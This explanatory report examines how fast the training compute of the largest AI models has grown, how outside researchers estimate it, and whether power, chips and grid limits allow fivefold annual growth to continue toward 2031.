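# Growth in AI Training Compute and the Five-Year Outlook for Economically Transformative Tools

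## Training compute and the steps of the five-year argument

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It excludes the operations the finished model performs when people use it. For the largest models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some forecasters argue that if this growth continues, AI tools able to reshape whole economies will arrive within about five years. Five years from late 2026 is about the end of 2031. Most published extrapolations stop at 2030, so the last year extends beyond them.

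The argument uses the number of operations performed in a data center to predict a change in national output. Its proponents disagree about how large a change to predict.

### What training compute counts

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that together turn an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the first stage, pretraining, as a loop. The developer feeds data into the network, which makes a prediction. Software then grades the prediction against the real data and shifts the parameters in a direction that should raise accuracy. The loop repeats over trillions of pieces of data. For a language model, the data is text, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token. In a later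 stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A count of FLOP measures work done, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does it. For pretraining, a short rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the correction is worked out. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits the approximation to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also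 uses it, but counts only the parameters in the network's linear layers in N, and treats separately the extra operations by which a model relates tokens to one another.

LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, makes a convenient example. It has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

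*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the same figure, but this is weak confirmation because the published number may well come from the same rule. The paper also estimates that LLaDA's developers would have used their compute better by training a 15-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes almost exactly the same amount. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ in quality.

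Training compute also grows faster than model size, because a larger model needs more data to make good use of its parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates, by one of its methods, that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the same method, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 220 billion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 110 times the compute for ten times the parameters.

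The rule has two practical weaknesses. First, it requires values for N and D, which developers do not always publish. For GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, *Inverse Scaling* had to use a token count inferred from a comparison with the training data of the model's successor. Second, the rule covers only pretraining. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to a majority now. If that is right, applying the rule to pretraining data alone would miss more than half of the compute used to train such a model.

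### Orders of magnitude and compounding

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Forecasters like this unit because it turns repeated multiplication into addition. Growth of 5x a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (the base-ten logarithm of 5), so five years of growth add up to about 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 3,125x.

| Growth per year | Growth over five years | Orders of magnitude over five years | Years needed for 1,000x |
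|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3,125x | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 4x | 1,024x | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 3x | 243x | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 2.5x | 98x | 2.0 | 7.5 |

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into large differences over five years. Growth of 5x a year produces about three times the five-year total of 4x a year, and 32 times the total of 2.5x a year. As the last column shows, compute still grows a thousandfold at 2.5x a year, but this takes a little over three years longer than at 5x. That delay is more than half of the five years the claim allows.

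### Published versions of the claim

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument by adding up orders of magnitude in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that algorithmic efficiency added another half order by letting models reach a given performance with less compute. Multiplying the two gains gives the growth in "effective compute". He then added "unhobbling", which covers tools, step-by-step reasoning, longer memory and other changes that let a model use abilities it already has.

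On his estimates, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4 (2023), and the models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-school student. A further increase of about five orders, or 100,000x, by the end of 2027 could plausibly produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. His trend rates give only four orders, or 10,000x, over four years. Getting to five requires either putting compute near the top of his range or counting almost five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

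Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind commissioned the report from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development, with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5x a year since 2010 and expects roughly that pace to last until 2030, provided investment keeps growing. The largest models would then take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 1,000 times the compute used for the leading models of 2025. Training one such model on the biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have taken more than 3,000 years.

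The report compares this increase to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That is somewhat generous, as Aschenbrenner estimates that the earlier increase was 3,000 to 10,000x in raw compute. Epoch AI gets from compute to capabilities by extrapolating scores on existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and it concludes that AI will be "at least as important as the Internet" by 2030. It treats better algorithms mainly as ways to use more compute. Epoch AI concedes that this is a key uncertainty, and that capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.

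80,000 Hours published its case in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. It multiplies 4x a year in training compute by 3x in algorithmic efficiency to get 12x a year in effective compute. It defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which is a stricter standard than Aschenbrenner's. It mainly argues that chip production, electricity and the supply of researchers cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, so either AI becomes good enough by about then to sustain its own progress, or progress slows. Absent a major pause, the author very roughly assigns 40% to a fast scenario with transformative systems in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, adding that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The percentages are considered judgments rather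 than results of a compute model. The timing depends little on compute and more on extending other trends, chiefly the length of the tasks that models can complete and the revenue of frontier AI companies, which at recent growth rates would go from about $100 billion a year to $10 trillion around 2030.

### From compute to output in five steps

All three versions rely on some form of the same chain:

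1. Developers keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs.
2. More compute and better algorithms produce better models.
3. Better models do more useful work.
4. Firms adopt them and reorganize around them.
5. The gains add up to a visible change in aggregate output.

The conclusion depends on all five steps, and this alone should temper confidence in it. If, for illustration, each step has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone could therefore find each step likely and still think the conclusion is probably false, at least when it has a fixed deadline.

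Yet one step of the argument can fail while the others hold. If a chip shortage froze the size of training runs tomorrow, algorithms could keep improving for a while, and firms could keep adopting existing models. Models could also keep improving while productivity statistics stayed flat, because other parts of a production process can limit or delay the gains. 80,000 Hours gives the example of software engineers who spend half their time coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, the same workload takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it did, so output rises to only about 1.8 times its previous level. Epoch AI points out that a new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 are probably already in trials, whatever AI does for early research in the meantime.

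The steps are not fully independent, however, because economic returns at the last step help fund training compute at the first. Training runs on the projected scale need hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors will want returns. In the strongest case against its own view, 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI masters well-defined tasks but stays poor at long, messy ones. Revenue would stop growing once the well-defined tasks were automated, investment would become harder to raise, and progress would slow. It is unclear how quickly disappointing revenue would reduce investment, because spending can run ahead of revenue for years. Epoch AI gives the example of e-commerce, whose sales took about a decade to match what companies had invested in information technology in 1999.

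### Three meanings of "reshaping the economy"

The mildest reading is that AI becomes a useful productivity tool. At a minimum, *AI in 2030* claims, AI assistants will probably raise researchers' day-to-day productivity by 10 to 20%, at least in work that does not involve experiments. The figure comes from trials with software engineers who used an early coding assistant, and Epoch AI allows that the true effect could be larger. 80,000 Hours' pessimistic case also fits this reading, since AI assistants are very knowledgeable but people remain the main bottleneck in both the economy and science.

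A stronger reading is that AI will be comparable to the Internet or electricity, a technology that spreads through most industries and changes how they work. This is Epoch AI's headline claim. In its rough model of the economy, doubling output in a tenth of the tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 1 to 2%, and doubling it in half of them would raise GDP by 6 to 10%. These are one-time increases in the level of output, and Epoch AI stresses that the model contains no timeline. The effect on annual growth depends on how quickly the gains arrive. A gain of 10% within five years would add almost 2 percentage points to annual growth, which could double the usual rate in a rich country. The same gain over twenty years would add about half a point, and economists might disagree for a long time about whether it was detectable.

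The most dramatic reading is growth many times faster than today's. 80,000 Hours holds that sufficiently widespread automation, including robotics, could trigger explosive growth and a century of scientific progress in a decade. It suggests that automating much of remote work could double the economy, and that even this may be conservative. A doubling is at least ten times the largest figure in Epoch AI's model. Aschenbrenner also belongs in this group, since he expected AGI to automate basically all cognitive jobs and set off a rapid feedback loop in AI research. He thought language models might still be as big a deal as the Internet if developers ran out of training data and progress stalled. He presents that as the disappointing outcome, but it is close to Epoch AI's headline claim.

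People who cite the compute trend in support of explosive growth therefore need a date for AI that can replace human workers across the board, which they cannot get from the trend. Epoch AI writes that scaling does not allow a prediction of when AI will perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. Existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and nobody knows how much more compute it would take to fix the remaining weaknesses, or whether compute alone would be enough. In 2025, Epoch AI gave proving a substantive new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its best internal model had solved over 100 open problems in mathematics, as 80,000 Hours reports. Epoch AI had thought such a result plausible before 2030 but could not derive a date for it from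 compute. The same is true of the other weaknesses it listed, including unreliable reasoning and trouble with consequential actions in the real world.

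## How fast training compute has grown and how it is estimated

The estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year comes from a trend line fitted to estimates for individual models. Developers rarely publish the compute used to train their largest models, so outside researchers estimate it from other public information. Most of the estimates used in forecasts come from Epoch AI. The growth rates it reports range from about 3x to almost 10x a year, depending on which models and years it includes.

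### Two ways to estimate a training run

The 6 × N × D rule estimates training compute from a model's parameter count, N, and the amount of training data, D. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, refines the rule in two ways. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. If the developer goes through the data several times, D has to count every pass.

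The alternative is to work from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported that the largest version took about 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 performs at most 125 trillion operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization this gives:

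2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Two of these inputs, the utilization rate and the number format, are assumptions. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% utilization, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI also did not state the number format, and chips run faster on shorter numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI thinks uncertainty about the format and related chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four.

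Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because that method doesn't require guessing utilization. It sorts its estimates into three confidence levels, with 90% intervals of within a factor of 3, 10, or 31. An estimate is within a factor of 3 if only utilization is unknown. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of the factor-of-31 level, because the information on its hardware and training time is second-hand. GPT-4's central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the interval around it runs from about twice the compute of GPT-3 to more than the largest published estimate for any model.

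Errors of this size distort a growth rate less than they distort a single estimate. If two models came out five years apart and the estimate for one is off by a factor of three, the annual growth between them is off by a factor of 1.25 (the fifth root of 3), so true growth of 5x a year could look like 4x or 6.2x. In a trend fitted to dozens of models, independent errors partly cancel, but a shared error, such as assuming too low a utilization for all recent models, does not.

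### What developers disclose

The quality of an estimate depends mostly on the developer. In a review of very large models, Epoch AI identified 33 that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated its estimates for nine of them as high-precision, none of which were for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For another eight, it gave no figure and judged only that the model had probably exceeded that threshold.

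| Developer | Public information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Training compute itself | Inflection-2: 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Meta | Parameters and training data | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI | Statements about chips and training time | Grok 2: 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Google | Some hardware details, supplemented by benchmark scores | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Anthropic | Remarks about training cost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
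| OpenAI | Benchmark scores, for most models after GPT-4 | GPT-4o: 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Remarks about training cost allow only rough estimates of compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI infers that the training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

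The benchmark method does not work for reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. Tests of whether more compute leads to better performance also have to exclude these estimates, as Epoch AI recommends, because the estimates are inferred from performance and would make the test circular.

### How the growth rate depends on the models and the start date

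OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* used both the operation count and the hardware method on several milestone systems. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* largely follows that analysis, and reports that OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch AI's director, and colleagues published a longer history that divided machine learning into three eras: the decades before deep learning, the deep learning era from about 2010, and an era of unusually large models from about 2016. They found that training compute grew about 4x a year between 2010 and 2022.

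Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many estimates and tried several selections of models. The table shows the results and two later estimates.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Notable models, later data | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7x | 4.3–5.2x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
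| Ten largest, two AlphaGo systems excluded | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Ten largest, AlphaGo included | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 4–6x |

A model counts as notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as more than 1,000 citations, a record score on a recognized benchmark, or heavy use in a product. In 2023 this very mixed group included both GPT-4 and PeptideBERT, a small biology model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took more than 400 million times as much compute to train. The growth rate for notable models therefore describes a typical well-known model, and a forecaster interested in the largest runs needs one of the other rows.

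Training compute for the ten largest models at any time has grown 5.3x a year over the long run, but growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early researchers used only a small part of the computing power they could have bought, so they could scale up quickly until about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind trained them by reinforcement learning, and most of the compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them raises the estimate of growth before 2018 and lowers the estimate for the period afterwards from 4.2x to 3.3x. They are no longer outliers in Epoch AI's list from September 2025, which gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a Google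 translation system from 2016. Epoch AI has evidently revised these estimates or changed what it counts, and either change would affect the measured slowdown.

Language models grew by 9.5x mainly because they were catching up. In 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, language models were small compared with the largest AI systems. They caught up with them around the time of GPT-3 in 2020, and growth among the largest language models then slowed to about 5x.

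Most people now quote the 5x a year in the last row. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, translates it into a doubling every 5.2 months and an increase of roughly 10,000x since 2020 in training compute among the five largest models at any time. Epoch AI gives an interval of 4x to 6x a year, which compounds to between about 1,000x and about 7,800x over five years.

A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had less guidance than the recent figures suggest. Data up to that point showed training compute growing 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to March 2023 at these rates would have put the largest model at roughly 8 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, respectively. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls between the two projections.

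### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A training run can grow because the developer uses more chips, buys faster ones or lets them run for longer. For 63 models that were among the ten largest at release since 2018, Epoch AI estimated a separate trend for each:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | about 33% |
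| Speed per chip | 1.41x | about 27% |

The three factors multiply, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. For run length, the numerator is log 1.53.

Training runs use many more chips than they did in 2016. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 chips that Google used for one system in 2016 with the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Epoch AI believes that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on about 80,000. An increase from 800 to 80,000 chips in a little over eight years is about 1.7x a year, close to the trend in the table.

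Chips' measured speed has grown partly through better hardware and partly through less precise arithmetic. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so some of the measured growth in FLOP comes from this change.

Epoch AI often says that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute, and that run length has grown by 1.4x a year since 2020. These figures come from different samples. They are inconsistent if total compute grows by 5x a year, because run length then accounts for only 21% of the growth, measured in logarithms (0.34 / 1.61). The third comes from the table above, where run length grows by 1.53x a year and the three factors multiply to about 3.65x. If run length grew by 1.4x instead and the other two factors stayed the same, its share would be about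 28%.

The discrepancy affects estimates of how fast compute will grow when runs stop getting longer. Dividing 5x by 1.4x to remove the effect of longer runs leaves growth of about 3.6x a year. But in the older sample, more chips and faster chips together account for only 1.69 × 1.41, or about 2.4x. An Epoch AI study of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, quoted by Human Progress, found a similar rate, with the performance of the leading machines growing by 2.5x a year. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the organization's head of data, Yafah Edelman, estimated that growth without longer runs would be 2.5x to 3x.

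The 3.6x figure is therefore probably at the high end. It assumes that everything other than run length keeps growing as fast as the 5x trend implies, including about 1.5x a year that measured chip trends do not explain. Utilization seems to have improved by about 1.1x a year, though Epoch AI has data on only 22 models. A difference in samples may explain part of the rest, since the number of chips contributed more among the five largest models than among the ten largest. Developers could also have used a growing share of their chips for a single run, which cannot continue indefinitely. Over five years, training compute would grow by about 80x at 2.4x a year, about 600x at 3.6x, and 3,125x at 5x.

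### The limit on run length

There is an economic reason not to train for too long. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date and can choose when to start. An earlier start allows more operations, but it commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. If L is the length of the run in years and g is the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve, the effective compute of the finished model is proportional to

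L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve by 3x a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.35x. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI reaches the same 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 that reflects uncertainty about both rates. Training runs for the five largest language models have grown 1.4x longer each year since 2020 (interval 1.3x to 1.5x). At that rate, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Rising budgets would give developers another reason to wait, but Epoch AI leaves them out because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

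A developer loses little by stopping a training run well before the nine-month limit, and may gain a lot by releasing the model sooner. By the formula above, a four-month run achieves about 80% of the maximum effective compute, and a two-month run about half. Edelman considers three to six months reasonable, because a company also needs time after pretraining to turn the model into a product and doesn't want to wait half a year to start that work.

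Run lengths may already have levelled off. *AI in 2030* cites recent reports that frontier training had settled at around two months, while Epoch AI's own trend, counting back from May 2027, would imply roughly five months at the time. If the reports are right, longer runs will not add to compute growth for most of the five-year forecast period. Developers could then still extend runs from two months to 8.6, which would multiply the compute of a run by 4.3, a one-time gain equal to about one year of growth at the current rate.

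If training runs stop getting longer, developers could compensate by adding chips faster. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5x a year, so the largest runs can grow faster than that for long only by taking a rising share of the world's chips. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasted, which leaves room for that share to rise for several years.

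### Little data since early 2025

The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. In 2026, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing by 5x a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, eight times as much as Grok 4. Either growth has slowed, or developers have trained models that large without revealing enough for an estimate.

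Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, shows how scarce information became. After OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it includes no Claude or Gemini models, and its only OpenAI models are two much smaller ones that anyone can download. The two highest estimates are for models from xAI, which has said more about its hardware than its competitors have.

The recent growth rate is sensitive to a single company, xAI, and to a few uncertain estimates. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to xAI's Grok 4, the largest estimate rose about 1,600x, or 4.2x a year. Without xAI's models, the largest on the list is GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth from GPT-3 falls to 3.9x a year. Epoch AI's review of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores, which would lower growth to 3.1x a year. Each of these rates compares only two models, which is a cruder method than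 fitting a trend to many.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If so, a company's best model is not always its largest training run, and forecasters cannot assume that each new flagship extends the compute trend. Edelman said in 2025 that OpenAI probably had clusters far larger than those used to train its released models, and that bigger models would follow, so a smaller run for GPT-5 would not mean that OpenAI had reached a limit. Months can pass between the start of a training run and the model's release, so estimates for released models always lag behind what developers are doing.

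Edelman nevertheless doubted that growth was still 5x, because new data centers were taking so long to build. She and Sevilla both thought developers could keep up the pace for a couple of years if they devoted entire clusters to single runs, but she did not expect them to. According to summaries from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing by 4x a year and OpenAI's by 3x. These amounts cover more than training, so they don't show whether the largest runs are still growing as fast as before.

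### What counts as training compute

When pretraining used nearly all of the compute, it hardly mattered which stages were counted as training. It matters now because reinforcement learning takes the larger share, according to 80,000 Hours. A year earlier, *AI in 2030* had cited reports that training after pretraining could soon reach the same scale as pretraining itself.

According to its documentation, Epoch AI includes the pretraining of any base model in a model's total compute and records fine-tuning in a separate column. Fine-tuning covers any distinct training phase that clearly starts from a pretrained model, so read literally it would usually include reinforcement learning. But the total for Grok 4 seems to include reinforcement learning too, since Edelman describes Grok 4 as Grok 3 plus additional reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI lists 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 3.5 × 10²⁶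 for Grok 3. If the total does include it, reinforcement learning made up about 30% of Grok 4's compute, or only 8% if the higher estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 is correct. The same subtraction gives 15% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate from the outside. The model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training on an attempt takes about 6 more. An attempt that the developer discards still uses the first 2 FLOP. An estimate therefore requires the number of tokens the model generated, which can be vastly larger than the amount of human data. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI reports tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and trillions of tokens generated by the model. The AlphaGo systems presented the same difficulty years earlier,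 since simulated games used most of their compute.

A shift towards reinforcement learning can also temporarily speed up the growth of training compute. If reinforcement learning goes from almost nothing to half of all training compute while pretraining stays the same size, the total doubles. Over two years, that is a factor of about 1.4 a year. A forecaster who extends the resulting trend assumes that reinforcement learning will keep growing at a pace that was possible only because it started so small.

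Training compute counts only the operations used to train the final version of a model, so it excludes experiments such as trial runs, abandoned models and tests of new algorithms. These now take a large share of developers' compute and compete with the final run for the same chips. A developer could double its spending on experiments and get a much better model from a run of the same size, with no growth in measured training compute. It could also produce a record run by pausing its experiments for a few months. For the five-year outlook, slower growth in the largest runs is therefore weak evidence that AI development as a whole is slowing, unless growth in compute for experiments and reinforcement learning is slowing too.

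## Power, chips, data and communication as limits on larger training runs

Growing the largest training run fivefold every year takes more electricity, chips and data, and faster links between chips. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of these would allow by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Its ranges are 80% intervals for runs of two to nine months. Several of its inputs are out of date, but readers can substitute newer figures because it converts every constraint into a maximum number of FLOP.

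### Power

The electricity available to a site limits the number of chips it can run:

C ≈ (site power ÷ power per chip) × speed per chip × utilization × training time

An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 W. Servers and networking roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%, which brings the total to about 1,700 W. A site with 1 GW can therefore run about 590,000 H100s. Working with 8-bit numbers, each chip performs at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilization, 100 days of training (8.64 million seconds) gives:

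590,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to do four times as much work per watt, which raises the result to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It estimated that a 1 to 5 GW campus could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The formula gives nearly the same range if a 1 GW campus runs for two months and a 5 GW campus runs for nine.

A developer can also spread a run over several sites. Epoch AI assumed that US data-center capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW in 2024 to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one run, the run could use about 8 GW. Given the uncertainty in these inputs, the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

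Epoch AI's 2024 power forecast assumed that training runs would get longer. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's training run, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI multiplied that power by 5,000, then divided by 4 for better chips, by 2 for the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and by 3 for longer runs, and arrived at about 6 GW. If runs stay at Llama's 72 days, the requirement rises to about 17 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* instead extended the 2.1x annual growth in the power demand of frontier runs, which gave about 10 GW for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2024 method gives about 8.5 GW for a run of that size if runs don't get longer, so the two forecasts roughly agree under that assumption.

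The largest known AI data center in November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and says that today's largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power. Running 1.5 million actual H100s would take about 2.6 GW, so newer chips have cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by more than half.

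All of Colossus 2 could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization. That is 20 times the estimate for Grok 4 and already reaches the bottom of the range that Epoch AI gave for a campus in 2030. Fivefold growth implies a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for November 2026, which the site could complete in about 77 days even with 16-bit numbers. A lack of chips at a single site therefore does not explain why no run of that size is publicly known. SpaceXAI may need the chips for other work, or the site may have reached its present size too recently to have finished one.

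Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time would need about 14.5 million H100-equivalents, or nearly four Hyperions. If Hyperion meets that forecast, the computing capacity of the largest site will have grown about 2.2x a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. It would then need to grow 1.6x a year to reach 14.5 million by the end of 2030.

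The grid may not keep up with sites of this size. In 2024, Epoch AI found that new US power plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete, and transformers could take two years to arrive. It also noted that the US added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, so adding tens of gigawatts a year has a precedent. A developer can avoid part of the wait by generating power on site, although few existing plants are large enough. Only 27 in the US had a capacity above 2.5 GW, and much of their output was already committed under long-term contracts.

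### The Texas pause

In Texas, data centers are waiting to connect to the grid. By August 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had requests from more than 1,800 projects for a total of 474 GW, compared with a record peak demand of a little over 90 GW. About 90% of the projects were data centers. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. In response, ERCOT stopped studying large new users and stopped giving data centers of 75 MW or more approval to switch on.

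According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, press reports in November that Texas had lifted its freeze on data centers were right about environmental permits but not about grid connections. The state permits, which Governor Abbott had also stopped in September, resumed by November 16. By November 28 there was still no public sign that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had lifted the pause on grid connections. ERCOT has to file two reports by December 10, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them a week later.

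Developers will build far less than the queue contains. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it placed 66 GW in its top tier and 128 GW in a second, and excluded 302 GW from the study. Even the top tier is several times the 10 GW that a frontier run might need in 2030, though most of that capacity would serve other purposes. The pause is therefore better evidence of how long a developer may have to wait than of how much power Texas could eventually supply. Developers can also avoid the pause by bringing their own power or building outside ERCOT's territory (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

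Other places have gone further. Jacobs mentions a statewide moratorium in New York. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data-center applications, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Epoch AI used utilities' growth forecasts as a guide for its 2024 ranges and did not model such local resistance.

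### Chips

An AI chip combines processors cut from a silicon wafer with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which deliver data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Joining the two requires a specialized step called advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, also does most of Nvidia's advanced packaging.

In 2024, the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips, while wafers were plentiful. Nvidia expected to ship up to 2 million H100s that year, which required about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity, from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a month in December 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026.

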